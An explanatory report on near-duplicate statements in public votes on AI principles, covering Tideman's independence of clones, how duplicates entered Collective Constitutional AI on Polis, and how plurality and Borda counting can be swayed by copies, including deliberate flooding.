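# Near-duplicate statements in public votes on AI principles: independence of clones, clone-proof voting rules and deduplication

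## What clones are and what independence of clones requires

Independence of clones is a test for voting rules. A rule passes if the outcome stays essentially the same when someone adds or removes a close copy of another option on the ballot. The test comes from social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Tideman (1987) proposed it in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, with ordinary elections in mind. It now matters for AI because some developers invite the public to write and vote on principles for an AI system, and written statements are much easier to copy than candidates. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, give the example of an organisation that votes on drafts of its guiding principles, where anyone can submit a near-duplicate of an existing draft.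 People also produce near-duplicates unintentionally when they have the same idea.

This happened in Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which the Collective Intelligence Project and the AI company Anthropic asked about a thousand American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) list the statements they treated as duplicates, including "The AI must be fair and impartial" and "The AI should be fair".

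Suppose both go on the ballot and the organisers need a single winner. Participants who care most about fairness now have two statements to support, while those who care most about truthfulness may have only one. It would be odd for fairness to lose or win just because it appeared twice. Whether either happens depends on how the organisers collect and count the votes.

### Rankings, margins and clone sets

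In this report, a statement is a short sentence that a participant or organiser submits for others to vote on. Voting theorists usually write about candidates or alternatives instead, but the mathematics is the same. A ranking is one participant's list of all the statements from best to worst. A voting rule takes every participant's ranking and returns a winner, or several if they tie.

The table below shows how twelve hypothetical participants rank statements from Collective Constitutional AI. The numbers come from an example by Berker and colleagues. "Truth" stands for "The AI should tell the truth" and "Accessibility" for "AI should be accessible for people with disabilities".

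| | 3 participants | 2 participants | 4 participants | 3 participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Fair and impartial | Fair | Truth | Accessibility |
| 2nd | Fair | Fair and impartial | Accessibility | Fair |
| 3rd | Truth | Truth | Fair | Fair and impartial |
| 4th | Accessibility | Accessibility | Fair and impartial | Truth |

Several voting rules use pairwise margins. The margin of A over B is the number of participants who prefer A to B minus the number who prefer B to A. Eight of the twelve participants prefer "Fair" to "Truth" and four prefer "Truth", so the margin of "Fair" over "Truth" is 4. Five prefer "Fair" to "Accessibility" and seven prefer "Accessibility", so the margin of "Fair" over "Accessibility" is −2.

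Tideman defines a set of clones as two or more candidates, but not all those on the ballot, such that no voter ranks a candidate outside the set between two members or tied with any member. In the table, the two fairness statements are clones because all twelve participants rank them next to each other, though participants disagree about which comes first and how high the pair belongs. "Truth" and "Accessibility" are not clones, because the last three participants rank both fairness statements between them. The other nine rank "Truth" and "Accessibility" next to each other, but one participant separating them is enough to disqualify the pair.

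*Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) uses both the first definition and an equivalent one for pairs, which is often easier to work with. Statements *x* and *y* are clones if, for every other statement *z*, each participant prefers *x* to *z* exactly when they prefer *y* to *z*. Clones therefore have identical margins against every statement outside the pair. "Fair and impartial", like its clone, beats "Truth" by 4 and loses to "Accessibility" by 2. The only new information from a second clone is how participants rank the clones against each other.

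Tideman based the definition on a spatial model. If voters place candidates in a shared space of perceived positions, and two candidates are very close together in it, no voter will rank a third between them. The definition picks out rankings that fit this model, but the same rankings can have other explanations.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, describe a looser definition. Under it, A and B are clones if any other option that loses to A by majority also loses to B, and any that beats A also beats B. They attribute this definition to 1996 work by Laffond and colleagues. Berker and colleagues reply that Laffond and colleagues gave two definitions, and that the one for sets of individual rankings is the same as Tideman's. From here on, "clones" is used in Tideman's strict sense.

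### The criterion

Tideman's criterion has two parts, and both apply whenever someone removes one clone from a ballot that contains a set of them.

1. The clone group wins after the removal if and only if it won before. It does not matter which member of the group wins.
2. Any statement outside the group wins after the removal if and only if it won before.

Let *x* and *y* be a pair of clones, *f(P)* the winners under rule *f* for the set of rankings *P*, and *P₋ₓ* the same rankings with *x* deleted. The first part requires that *f(P)* contain *x* or *y* exactly when *f(P₋ₓ)* contains *y*. The second requires, for every other statement *z*, that *f(P)* contain *z* exactly when *f(P₋ₓ)* does. Because both conditions are equivalences, they cover adding a clone as well as removing one.

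Plurality, under which the statement with the most first places wins, fails both parts on the table above. "Truth" wins with four first places, while "Fair and impartial" and "Accessibility" have three each and "Fair" has two. Deleting "Fair" passes its two first places to "Fair and impartial", which then wins with five. The deletion makes the group win and "Truth", an outsider, lose, although no participant changed their mind.

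Tideman had exploited the same weakness at the age of twelve. He was running for class treasurer against Michelle, and he nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He received 13 votes, Michelle 12 and Charlotte 11. If all of Charlotte's voters had Michelle as their second choice, Michelle would have won 23 to 13 without Charlotte on the ballot.

A rule can fail the criterion in three ways. In vote-splitting, adding a clone makes its group lose, as in the class election. In teaming, adding a clone makes its group win. In crowding, adding a clone of one statement changes the winner among the other statements.

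Whether clones cause vote-splitting or teaming depends on how the rule counts votes. Berker and colleagues give the example of a rule that elects whichever candidate the fewest voters rank last. An unpopular candidate gains from a clone under that rule, because the two split the last-place votes. Crowding is the hardest to spot, since the clones themselves neither gain nor lose. In one of Tideman's examples, 48 voters use the Borda rule, which gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below them on each ballot. With four candidates, *x* wins, but adding *w*, a clone of the losing candidate *v*, makes *y* win.

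Few rules avoid all three failures. The best known that do are ranked pairs, the Schulze rule and instant runoff.

### Which clone wins

The criterion covers whether a group of clones wins but leaves open which clone in the group does. This is deliberate, since a clone that participants prefer to the original may well deserve to replace it. But a rule can satisfy the criterion and still choose poorly between clones.

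Instant runoff does so on the table above. It repeatedly eliminates the statement with the fewest first places and passes its votes to the next remaining choice on each ballot. "Fair" is eliminated first, and its two votes bring "Fair and impartial" to five. "Accessibility" is eliminated next, and its three votes also go to "Fair and impartial", which then beats "Truth" by eight to four. The fairness group wins, as it would have with only one fairness statement on the ballot. Yet nine of the twelve participants preferred "Fair" to "Fair and impartial".

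Berker and colleagues study a stronger requirement, composition consistency, that closes this gap. Roughly, a voting rule must give the same result as a two-stage contest that uses the rule first to choose among the clone groups, each treated as a single candidate, and then to choose within the winning group. Instant runoff fails this requirement in this example because "Fair" would win a second stage between the two fairness statements by nine to three.

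The difference between clones may be small in a vote for class treasurer, but the exact wording matters in a principle that will steer a model's training. When Huang and colleagues merged the two real statements, they kept "The AI must be fair and impartial" because it subsumed the other. A vote that satisfied independence of clones would not have assured them that participants wanted the word "impartial".

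### Why not demand more

Kenneth Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, from the 1950s, requires protection against every spoiler, not only clones. As Conitzer and colleagues put it, the collective preference between A and B should depend only on individuals' preferences between A and B. For a contest with one winner, the corresponding requirement is that removing any loser, clone or not, does not change the winner.

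If a rule treats all statements alike and removing a losing statement never changes its winner, the rule would also be independent of clones. Removing a losing clone would change nothing. Suppose instead that the winner *x* is removed and an outsider *z* wins rather than *x*'s clone *y*. Removing the other losers in each case leaves two-way races in which *x* beats *z* and *z* beats *y*. But every participant ranks *x* and *y* the same way against *z*, so the ballots in the two races are identical except that *y* replaces *x*, and the results cannot differ.

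The stronger demand is too strict. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 12 of 23 voters prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C, and 15 prefer C to A. Under any rule that follows the majority when two options remain, removing one of the losers changes the winner: if A wins, removing B makes C win; if B wins, removing C makes A win; and if C wins, removing A makes B win. Arrow's theorem is more general. It shows that the only rule for collective rankings that meets his independence condition and a few other mild ones is dictatorship, in which one person's preferences determine the ranking. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a workable rule can satisfy only a weaker form of the independence condition.

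Independence of clones is one such weakening. It doesn't apply to the 23-voter example, because no two of the three options are clones. It applies only when a new option adds no information about how its group of clones compares with the other options, which is when there is the least reason to let the new option change the result.

### Ballots without rankings

Participants in Collective Constitutional AI saw statements one at a time on Polis, an online platform for collecting and voting on opinions, and answered "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure". Unlike a ranking, these votes show whether a participant finds a statement acceptable, but they show little about the order in which the participant would put the statements. For example, someone who agrees with all four statements in the table has not indicated which comes first. Nobody can check Tideman's definition against such votes, because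 it concerns what voters rank between two statements, and these participants were not asked to rank any.

Tideman met the same difficulty with approval voting, in which voters mark as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most marks wins. He offered a partial substitute that covers only "perfect clones", candidates so alike that every voter would rank them as tied. A voter who approves of one can be expected to approve of all, so their number has no effect on whether they are among the winners. The number of ordinary clones can still change the result. If every pupil in the class election had approved only of a first choice, the count would again have been 13, 12 and 11, and Tideman would again have become treasurer. His argument also concerns a contest for one winner, whereas Collective Constitutional AI needed a list of principles.

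### Duplicates in the text, clones in the votes

Statements with nearly the same wording may not be clones, because whether statements are clones depends on how people vote on them.

In the two fairness statements, "must" is firmer than "should", and people differ on how firm they want to be with a machine. "Impartial" also adds something. A participant who thinks fairness sometimes means taking the side of people who have been badly treated could reasonably place "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities", which the organisers had put on the ballot, below "The AI should be fair" and above "The AI must be fair and impartial". That one ranking is enough to stop the two fairness statements from being clones, however the other thousand participants vote. Delemazure considers perfect clones unlikely in any large political election because, with enough voters, someone will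 have unusual preferences.

Statements can also be clones without being duplicates. If every participant ranked truthfulness and accessibility in the top two places, in either order, those statements would be clones even though they mean different things. Such coincidences are more likely when ballots are short. As Delemazure's calculation implies, a ranking of *m* statements has *m* − 1 neighbouring pairs out of *m*(*m* − 1)/2, so an average pair is adjacent on 2/*m* of the ballots. That share is half with four statements, and would be under one per cent with the 275 statements that remained in Collective Constitutional AI after moderation.

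Accidental clones do little harm, because the criterion doesn't require merging or deleting them, only that a clone's presence not change the outcome for the other statements. Paraphrases that participants rank apart are a harder case. One can argue that the participants saw a difference that an organiser skimming the list missed. But a participant may also separate two paraphrases through inattention, and the guarantee no longer applies in either case. Delemazure cites 2025 work on AI alignment by Procaccia and colleagues that starts from content instead, treating alternatives with similar features as approximate clones. This doesn't require every participant to rank the statements together, but someone has to decide which features count.

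Clone status also depends on the other statements on the ballot. Two statements that every participant ranks next to each other stop being clones if someone adds a third and even one participant ranks it between them.

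## How duplicate statements enter an open process

Polis participants can add statements while others are already voting, so the list grows until the organisers close the process. In an ordinary election, nominations close before voting begins, and everyone votes on the same list. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) describes platforms like Polis as a loop in which people submit ideas, others react to them, and a summary of the reactions prompts more ideas. Each round of submissions can introduce duplicates.

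The Polis format makes duplicates more likely. As Grossi notes, every Polis statement is an independent piece of text, whereas users of LiquidFeedback, another participation platform, can link a proposal to an earlier one they want to improve. A Polis participant who likes "The AI should be fair" but wants to add "and impartial" can agree with the statement as it is or write a second one, but can't propose an amendment.

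### Seed statements

The Collective Constitutional AI process ran in July 2023. PureSpectrum, a survey company, recruited the participants, and Huang and colleagues report a sample of 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography. Participants had to say they had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. The organisers added this filter after pilots without it attracted confused and spammy submissions.

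Huang and colleagues say in their announcement of the project that they built a prototype on a different platform, All Our Ideas, where participants rank ideas, and abandoned it at the last minute. That platform would have given them data closer to the rankings that Tideman's definition of clones depends on.

The organisers opened the vote with 21 seed statements, to give the first participants something to vote on and show them what a usable statement looked like. In pilots without seeds, people had often proposed rules that were out of scope. Seven of the seeds drew on the principles Anthropic already used to train its models. The organisers chose the rest to cover a range of views, including controversial ones.

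Seeds can prevent duplicates, because a participant who finds their idea already on the list has no need to submit it. But seeds can also prompt duplicates. One seed was "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and a participant later submitted "AI should not encourage racism". Another was "The AI shouldn't cause harm to the user or anyone else", and the list came to include "The AI should never be harmful to anyone" and "The ai should not hurt humans". The participants who wrote these statements may have been echoing the seeds, may never have seen them, or may have thought their own wording was better.

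Some of the organisers' own seed statements also overlapped. One was that the AI should act on "values of universal human equality", and the next was that it should respect several human rights, including "universal equality".

### Voting before writing

The organisers modified Polis so that participants had to cast at least 30 votes, or vote on every statement if there were fewer than 30, before they could add their own. Huang and colleagues say this helped to reduce duplicates and nonsense, but they don't quantify the reduction.

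A simple calculation shows when such a rule helps. Suppose a participant votes on 30 statements drawn at random from a list of *N*. They have a 30/*N* chance of seeing any particular statement, and so a 1 − 30/*N* chance of missing it.

| Statements on the list | Chance of having missed a given statement after 30 votes |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0% |
| 60 | 50% |
| 100 | 70% |
| 200 | 85% |
| 275 | 89% |

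When the list held only the 21 seed statements, the first participants had to vote on all of them before writing their own, so the protection was complete. By the time the list reached 275 statements, its length after moderation, a participant who had cast only the minimum number of votes had about a nine in ten chance of having missed a given statement. Even if the list already contained five versions of an idea, 56 per cent of such participants would have missed all five.

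A fixed minimum number of votes therefore protects least when the list of statements is longest. To keep the chance of a miss at 50 per cent, the organisers would have had to ask each participant for 138 votes by the end. That is a lot to ask in a survey, and the instructions allowed participants to finish after 40.

The main accidental cause of duplicates is that nobody reads everything already submitted. Huang and colleagues give this explanation in their announcement, saying that some participants may not have seen similar ideas because of how Polis chooses which statements to show. Grossi treats this as a general problem, since a large process can easily produce more ideas than any participant could consider.

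Duplicates can also arise when many people take part at once, because two of them can write the same statement before either sees the other's. The numbering in the project's statement data suggests that around fifty submissions arrived in an hour and a quarter on the morning of 11 July.

Some duplicates come from participants repeating themselves rather than from missed reading. In the same data, one participant submitted "AI should be adaptable, accessible and flexible to people with disabilities" and "AI should be accessible for people with disabilities" 35 seconds apart. Perhaps the participant wanted a simpler version, or thought the first had not gone through. A voting minimum does not prevent this, because it applies only before a participant's first statement. Another participant submitted five statements in under 80 seconds, and the moderators accepted all of them.

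### Moderation

Participants submitted 1,127 statements. The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated them, using criteria it had agreed on with Anthropic in advance. It removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant, badly phrased or technically infeasible. For example, it removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything.

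That left 275 statements, roughly a quarter of what people wrote. The moderators removed the other 852, some for being duplicates and others for different reasons, so 852 is only an upper limit on the number of duplicates they caught.

The moderators didn't catch every duplicate. Those that the organisers merged after the vote included ten statements on objectivity or lack of bias and six on avoiding harm. Some of these differ in substance. One of the six is that the AI should discourage self-harm, which goes further than not causing harm. Moderators may delete a distinct idea if they remove such a statement as a duplicate, though keeping it leaves participants with another similar statement to vote on.

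Moderation can also create duplicates. Where possible, the moderators rewrote a statement instead of deleting it, turning "Never sexually harass" into "The AI should never sexually harass users". This saves usable ideas that people expressed badly, but it also fits them to a common template, so two submissions that began with different wording can end up much more alike.

If moderators remove a duplicate as soon as it arrives, it takes up only their own time. If they remove it a day later, participants will already have used votes on it that could have gone to other statements.

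### Routing and the spread of votes

Once statements are on the list, a platform can either show everyone the same ranking, as a search engine does, or show different statements to different people, according to Grossi. Polis takes the second approach, which its developers call opinion routing. Grossi writes that Polis ranks the statements and shows each one with a probability proportional to its position in the ranking.

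Statements are drawn at random, with some more likely to be drawn than others. Nothing in the process Grossi describes depends on wording, so two versions of one idea are drawn separately. One participant may see both, another only one, and a third neither. The two versions therefore get votes from different but partly overlapping sets of people.

Each version also uses some of a limited number of votes. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI cast 38,252 votes, an average of about 139 for each of the 275 statements left after moderation. Without moderation, the same number of votes across all 1,127 submissions would have averaged about 34 each.

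The difference affects how reliable a result is. If 70 per cent of the whole sample would agree with a statement and 139 randomly chosen participants vote on it, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 8 percentage points. With 34 votes it is about 15, which makes the result nearly useless for distinguishing a fairly popular statement from a very popular one. The consensus score used to select statements for the constitution depends on agreement within each opinion group, which has even fewer votes.

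Participants who see both fairness statements can agree with both, so this dilution doesn't force them to choose between duplicates as vote-splitting does. But duplicates do use up participants' attention. If votes had been spread evenly, the six statements on avoiding harm would have taken about 830 votes, almost enough for every participant to have voted once on a single combined statement. Adding the six results together afterwards wouldn't give the same information, because some people would have voted on several versions and others on none.

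The figure of 139 assumes, for convenience, that votes were spread evenly, and also that none went to statements the moderators later removed. In the project's data, vote counts vary widely. "The AI should not make me repeat myself" received 57 votes and "The AI shouldn't be censored at all" received 980. Counts differed even between two seeds that the organisers added three seconds apart. The first, which put the common good above individual preferences or rights, received 953 votes, and the second, which put individual liberty above collective welfare, received 131.

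The 21 seeds received 8,114 votes, an average of 386 each and about a fifth of the total. These counts also cast doubt on Huang and colleagues' claim that the choice of seeds was unlikely to have made a material difference to the final output because only the first few voters were more likely to see them. Participants kept voting on the seeds well after the first few voters, though this doesn't show that other seeds would have led to a different constitution. A participant whose idea duplicated a seed was competing with a statement that already had a large share of the votes.

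Huang and colleagues report an average of 34 votes per person, but dividing their 38,252 votes by their 1,002 participants gives 38. Someone may have divided by the 1,127 statements instead, which does give 34. The average may also include people whom the organisers later excluded. The two opinion groups in the project's chart have 708 and 386 members, or 1,094 in all, which is more than the reported sample. The announcement says that its version of the chart uses data from before the organisers removed invalid participants. Dividing by 1,094 gives 35, close to the published average. If all the votes came from the reported sample of 1,002, 38 is the better figure.

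A similar exercise suggests that moderation can affect the number of votes per statement more than the number of votes each participant casts does. *Understanding Americans’ Views on AI*, by Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill, reports on a Polis survey of just over 1,000 Americans, who cast 77 votes each on average, about twice as many as in Collective Constitutional AI. The organisers supplied about 150 seed statements and kept about 1,000 from participants, while moderators removed 300 others. The 87,317 votes were therefore spread over some 1,150 statements, an average of about 76 each, which is little more than half the average in Collective Constitutional AI.

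Removing fewer statements may have been the right choice for a survey that sought to map opinion in detail. It also meant that the average participant voted on about 7 per cent of the list, compared with 14 per cent in Collective Constitutional AI, and so was less likely to notice that someone had already made their point.

### Deliberate duplication

Everything so far can happen when all the participants act in good faith. Someone can also deliberately flood a process with versions of a statement to help it win, crowd out others, or make an opinion look more common than it is.

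The simplest method is for a campaign group to ask its supporters to take part and submit its favourite principle in their own words. This requires no deception about identity, since each supporter is a real person who may sincerely hold the view. An organiser would see many similar statements from many accounts, as they would if the idea were popular without a campaign.

Other campaigns submit comments from invented people. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. It received more than 22 million, and New York's attorney general later concluded that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry accounted for about 8.5 million, and a single college student, who opposed the repeal, used software to submit 7.7 million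 more under invented names. Because the commission was collecting comments, not holding a vote, the fake comments mainly made the genuine ones harder to find. In a Polis process, each fake comment that got past the moderators would also have become a statement for other participants to vote on.

Anyone who can open several accounts can submit a version of the same statement from each, and the duplicates will appear to have separate authors. Collective Constitutional AI had some protection against this because its participants came through a survey company, but a process with a public link has much less.

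The voting minimum, which makes honest participants read other statements before they write their own, is a weak defence here. To submit one statement from each of 100 accounts, an attacker would have to cast 3,000 votes, which would be tedious by hand but easy with a script. The rule would also give the attacker a reason to vote on a large scale, because those votes could support duplicates already on the list. They would equal about 8 per cent of all the votes in Collective Constitutional AI.

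Language models have also made duplicates easier to write. Organisers can catch a form letter by searching for identical text, but a model can reword one principle a hundred times in a few minutes without repeating a sentence. Moderators then have to compare meanings, as they already do with accidental duplicates. This is harder at scale than searching for identical text, and it doesn't reveal who is acting in bad faith, since a hundred honest people with the same idea would also word it differently.

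*Rules Before Oracles* (Syed, Zanker and Silaghi, 2026) tests coordinated flooding on a simulated electorate. The setting differs from a vote on AI principles. Simulated voters decide on a proposition after seeing a short selection of others' arguments, which a published rule picks using endorsements and the links between arguments. The paper measures completeness, the share of all reasons then in circulation that appeared in a voter's selection.

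In the attack closest to duplication, a coalition submitted many arguments that all gave the same reason. Completeness fell from 0.81 to 0.34, so a typical voter went from seeing most of the reasons in circulation to seeing about a third. To test whether the number of submissions caused the drop, Syed and colleagues ran a comparison with the same submission rate and pool size. They attribute about four-fifths of the drop to the arguments all giving the same reason.

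They also tried a defence that adjusts the weight of each link between arguments for the number of authors behind it. With this defence, completeness under attack fell to 0.44 instead of 0.34, which recovered about a fifth of the loss. The coalition tried to get round the adjustment by having members co-sign one another's links, but this made it weaker. During flooding, random selection had better coverage than the rule, at least when every argument gave a proper reason. But the rule put reasons in a better order, which matters if voters stop reading partway down.

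Simulated voters don't get bored, take offence or notice repetition, so the exact numbers are weak evidence of how a real public would react. The basic mechanism is more general, because a voter who can read only a few items sees fewer distinct reasons when many of them repeat one another. The attack worked even though the simulation authenticated its participants. Identity checks wouldn't stop a hundred real supporters from submitting the same idea, but the defence still depends on them, because otherwise one person with a hundred accounts could pass for a hundred authors.

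## How plurality and Borda treat duplicates

Plurality and Borda, two of the simplest rules for counting rankings, both fail independence of clones. Having several versions of the same idea on the ballot can make a popular idea lose under plurality and an unpopular one win under Borda.

Plurality counts only first places, while Borda gives a statement one point for every statement a participant ranks below it. On a ballot with *m* statements, a first place is therefore worth *m* − 1 Borda points and a last place is worth zero.

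Borda scores can also be calculated by comparing statements in pairs, which makes the effect of duplicates easier to see. If *W(A, Z)* is the number of participants who prefer *A* to *Z*, the Borda score of *A* is the sum of *W(A, Z)* over every other statement *Z*. Each *Z* adds one count to the sum, and a clone of *Z* adds the same count again.

The examples with 100 participants use invented numbers. In all of them, the duplicates are also clones in the strict sense.

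### Plurality and vote-splitting

Suppose 55 of 100 participants prefer H, "The AI should avoid causing harm", to F, "The AI should protect free speech", and the other 45 prefer F. With only these two statements on the ballot, H wins. Someone then submits a second wording of H, and H's supporters split 30 to 25 on which wording they prefer.

| Invented numbers | 30 participants | 25 participants | 45 participants |
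|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | H, first wording | H, second wording | F |
| 2nd | H, second wording | H, first wording | H, first wording |
| 3rd | F | F | H, second wording |

F now wins with 45 first places against 30 and 25 for the two wordings of H, although 55 participants prefer both wordings to F. To beat F, one wording would need at least 46 of those 55 first places (84 per cent). If each of H's supporters picked a wording by tossing a coin, the chance of either wording reaching 46 would be less than one in a million.

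Further wordings make this worse. If a share *p* of participants prefers H and they divide equally among *k* wordings, each wording gets *p*/*k* of the first places. H wins only if *p*/*k* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, if *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). With two wordings, H needs more than two-thirds of participants, and with ten it needs about 91 per cent. Collective Constitutional AI did not use plurality, but its list included ten statements on objectivity or lack of bias.

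Tideman notes that political parties help prevent vote-splitting in elections, but in doing so deny the full electorate a choice among similar candidates. An open process has no parties to choose one wording in advance. H's supporters could still agree to back the same wording if they knew which was ahead, but a participant who sees 40 statements out of 275 may not know that a second wording exists.

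Vote-splitting also gives F's supporters a reason to submit new wordings of H. A new wording must attract at least 11 of H's 55 supporters for F to win outright. Political campaigns have tried something similar. In *Cloning in Elections*, Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2014) cite a 2010 New York Times report about a Republican operative who recruited drifters and homeless people as Green Party candidates and admitted that they might take votes from the Democrats.

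### Borda and teaming

When H and F again have one wording each, their Borda scores equal their first-place counts, 55 for H and 45 for F. Someone then adds a copy of F so clumsily worded that all 100 participants rank it just below F.

| Invented numbers | Points from each of 55 participants | Points from each of 45 participants | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 2 | 0 | 110 |
| F | 1 | 2 | 145 |
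| Copy of F | 0 | 1 | 45 |

F wins by 35 points, although nobody has changed their mind about F and H. All 100 participants, including the 55 who oppose F, give F a point for ranking above its copy. Only those 55 give H a point for ranking above the copy. F therefore gains 45 points on H, which more than closes the original 10-point gap.

The same calculation works for any level of support. Let *p* be the share of participants who prefer H to F, and *k* the number of versions of F, including the original. Suppose everyone ranks the versions in the same order, with the original on top. In points per participant:

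- H gets *k* points from the share *p* that prefers it to F and none from the rest, so it scores *pk*.
- F gets *k* − 1 points from everyone for being better than its copies, and one more from the share 1 − *p* that prefers it to H, so it scores *k* − *p*.

F wins when *k* − *p* is greater than *pk*, which rearranges to *k* > *p*/(1 − *p*).

| Share that prefers H | *p*/(1 − *p*) | Versions of F needed to win |
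|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.2 | 2 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 2 |
| 75% | 3 | 4 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 |
| 99% | 99 | 100 |

This condition is equivalent to the plurality threshold, because *k* > *p*/(1 − *p*) rearranges to *p* < *k*/(*k* + 1). So if splitting H into ten equally popular wordings makes it lose under plurality, adding nine inferior versions of F, for ten in total, makes F win under Borda.

The effect depends on the order in which participants rank the copies. Suppose someone adds a copy of F that is just as good as the original, so that 50 participants prefer each version. Each version of F now gets 50 points from participants who rank it above the other version and 45 from those who rank it above H, a total of 95. H still has 110, so its lead has grown from 10 points to 15.

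More copies don't help F if participants continue to split evenly. Each of the *k* versions then gets an average of (*k* − 1)/2 points per participant from comparisons with the others, plus 1 − *p* from the comparison with H. H gets an average of *pk*, so it leads each version by (*k* + 1)(*p* − ½). When a majority prefers H, H stays ahead and its lead grows with every copy.

Between these extremes, one copy of F is enough for F to win if at least 66 of the 100 participants rank the original above the copy. If at least 66 prefer the copy, the copy wins. A recognisably worse paraphrase can therefore win the vote for F's supporters, while an equally good one doesn't help them. Under Borda, the worse copy is riskier to leave on the list, though moderators might keep it because nobody would choose it.

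Adding one copy of an option can change the winner under Borda. Conitzer and colleagues use a 23-voter example to show that well-known rules can rank the same three options differently. In that example, Borda gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20. If someone adds a copy of A that every voter ranks just below A, A goes from last place to first, with 43 points to C's 40 and B's 35. Copying B in the same way instead would make B win.

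### Borda and crowding

A copy can also change which of two other statements ranks higher. Suppose participants vote on A ("The AI should admit when it is unsure"), B ("The AI should be brief") and X ("The AI should explain every answer").

| Invented numbers | 65 participants | 20 participants | 15 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | B | A | A |
| 2nd | A | X | B |
| 3rd | X | B | X |

B wins by 145 points to 135. Someone then submits "The AI should always give its reasons", and everyone ranks it next to X. A now wins by 235 to 225, because more voters rank A above X than rank B above X.

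| Invented numbers | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B compared with each other | 35 | 65 |
| Each compared with X | 100 | 80 |
| **Total before the copy** | **135** | **145** |
| Each compared with the copy of X | 100 | 80 |
| **Total after the copy** | **235** | **225** |

Everyone prefers A to X, but only 80 participants prefer B to X. With the copy of X included, Borda counts that comparison twice, which gives A another 20 points over B. Each further copy would add 20 more. B loses even though 65 of the 100 participants rank it first.

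A paraphrase of X has the same effect whether or not participants prefer it to the original. The person who submitted it may have no opinion about A and B, and neither version of X comes close to winning. This makes crowding easier to cause by accident than teaming. In an open process, the ideas that participants happen to submit most often will have the most influence on how the other ideas rank against each other. If the ten statements on objectivity had been clones in a Borda vote, every other statement's comparison with that one idea would have counted ten times.

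Plurality would handle both Borda examples correctly, because neither copy takes first-place votes from another statement. H would beat F by 55 to 45, and B would beat A by 65 to 35. Borda would handle the vote-splitting example correctly. The two wordings of H would total 210 points however participants ordered them, so at least one would have 105 or more, against 90 for F.

*Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance* (2026) distinguishes plurality from other voting rules by four conditions. Three require equal treatment of voters, equal treatment of alternatives, and consistent results when two electorates combine. Borda meets these three but fails the fourth, a condition on clones called 1-Clone Invariance. This condition can't be as strong as Tideman's criterion, because plurality satisfies it but fails Tideman's.

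### What a campaign can achieve with copies

Most researchers who study clones ask which voting rules are safe from them. Elkind and colleagues instead consider a campaign manager who can add copies of any candidate to help a particular one win. They consider this realistic in settings such as a vote among software agents on a joint plan, where any agent can easily propose a minor variation. Voters rank the copies of a candidate together, but the manager can't control the order of the copies. The manager succeeds if the chosen candidate, or any copy of it, wins or ties for first place.

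The table gives their main results for a statement that is not already winning.

| | Plurality | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| Copies can make it win under at least one ordering of the copies | If at least one participant ranks it first | If there is no other statement that everyone prefers to it |
| Copies can make it win under every ordering | Never | Sometimes |
| Finding the cheapest copies that work under at least one ordering | Easy | Easy if every copy costs the same, but NP-hard if costs vary |

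Under plurality, the manager makes copies of each rival that has more first places than the chosen statement. The number of versions required is the rival's first places divided by the chosen statement's, rounded up. If the chosen statement had 5 first places and its rivals had 55 and 40, the rivals would have to appear in 11 and 8 versions respectively. If each rival's supporters divided evenly among its versions, no version would have more than 5 first places.

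Such an even split is unlikely, but the manager can compensate by adding more copies. Elkind and colleagues prove that if voters order the copies at random, enough copies can bring the chance of success as close to 100 per cent as the manager likes. The chance never reaches 100 per cent, because all of a rival's supporters might choose the same version.

Under Borda, the manager can copy the chosen statement itself. If everyone ranks the versions in the same order, the number of copies needed to catch each statement ahead of it is the gap in points divided by the number of participants who prefer the chosen statement, rounded up. The manager needs the largest of these numbers, plus the original. In the first Borda example, H leads F by 10 points and 45 participants prefer F, so F needs one copy, for two versions in total. With enough copies, a statement can win even if 99 of 100 participants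 rank it below its only rival.

A manager who can't rely on everyone ranking the copies in the same order may do better to copy a statement other than the one they want to win. Elkind and colleagues give an example with four voters, in which *a* has 9 points and *c* has 8. Copying *c* doesn't guarantee that it wins, because if voters split evenly over the order of the copies, each new copy adds 2 points to every version of *c* and 3 to *a*. But all four voters rank *b* just below *c*, so replacing *b* with three copies makes *c* win by 16 points to 15, whatever order the voters put the copies in.

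In an open process, F's supporters could do this by writing a plainly worse version of F and paraphrasing it as often as necessary. Participants could rank the paraphrases in any order, as long as they all ranked the original F higher. Elkind and colleagues assume that the manager knows everyone's rankings, but this plan doesn't require that. Each inferior copy adds one point per participant to F's score, and no other statement can gain more than that.

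The hardness result offers little protection. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as difficult as a large family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Elkind and colleagues prove NP-hardness for Borda when some statements take more effort to copy than others or are impossible to copy. In an open process, every copy takes about the same effort, a minute of typing or less with a language model, which is the easy case. Hardness also concerns worst cases, and a campaign may need only a rough plan that works. Elkind and colleagues leave open whether there is an efficient way to find copies that guarantee a win under Borda.

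The calculation can also be easy when organisers want several winners. *The Complexity of Cloning Candidates in Multiwinner Elections* (Neveling and Rothe, 2020) studies a version of Borda that selects a fixed number of the highest-scoring candidates. The manager can efficiently find out whether copies could get a chosen candidate selected under some ordering if every copy costs the same, but the problem is again NP-hard if costs vary.

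### The case for Borda

The usual arguments for Borda are that it is simple and uses the whole ranking. Plurality ignores everything below first place, so it can't distinguish a statement that most participants rank second from one that most rank last. According to Tideman, Borda reasoned that a candidate's estimated merit should rise by the same amount for each candidate a voter ranks below it.

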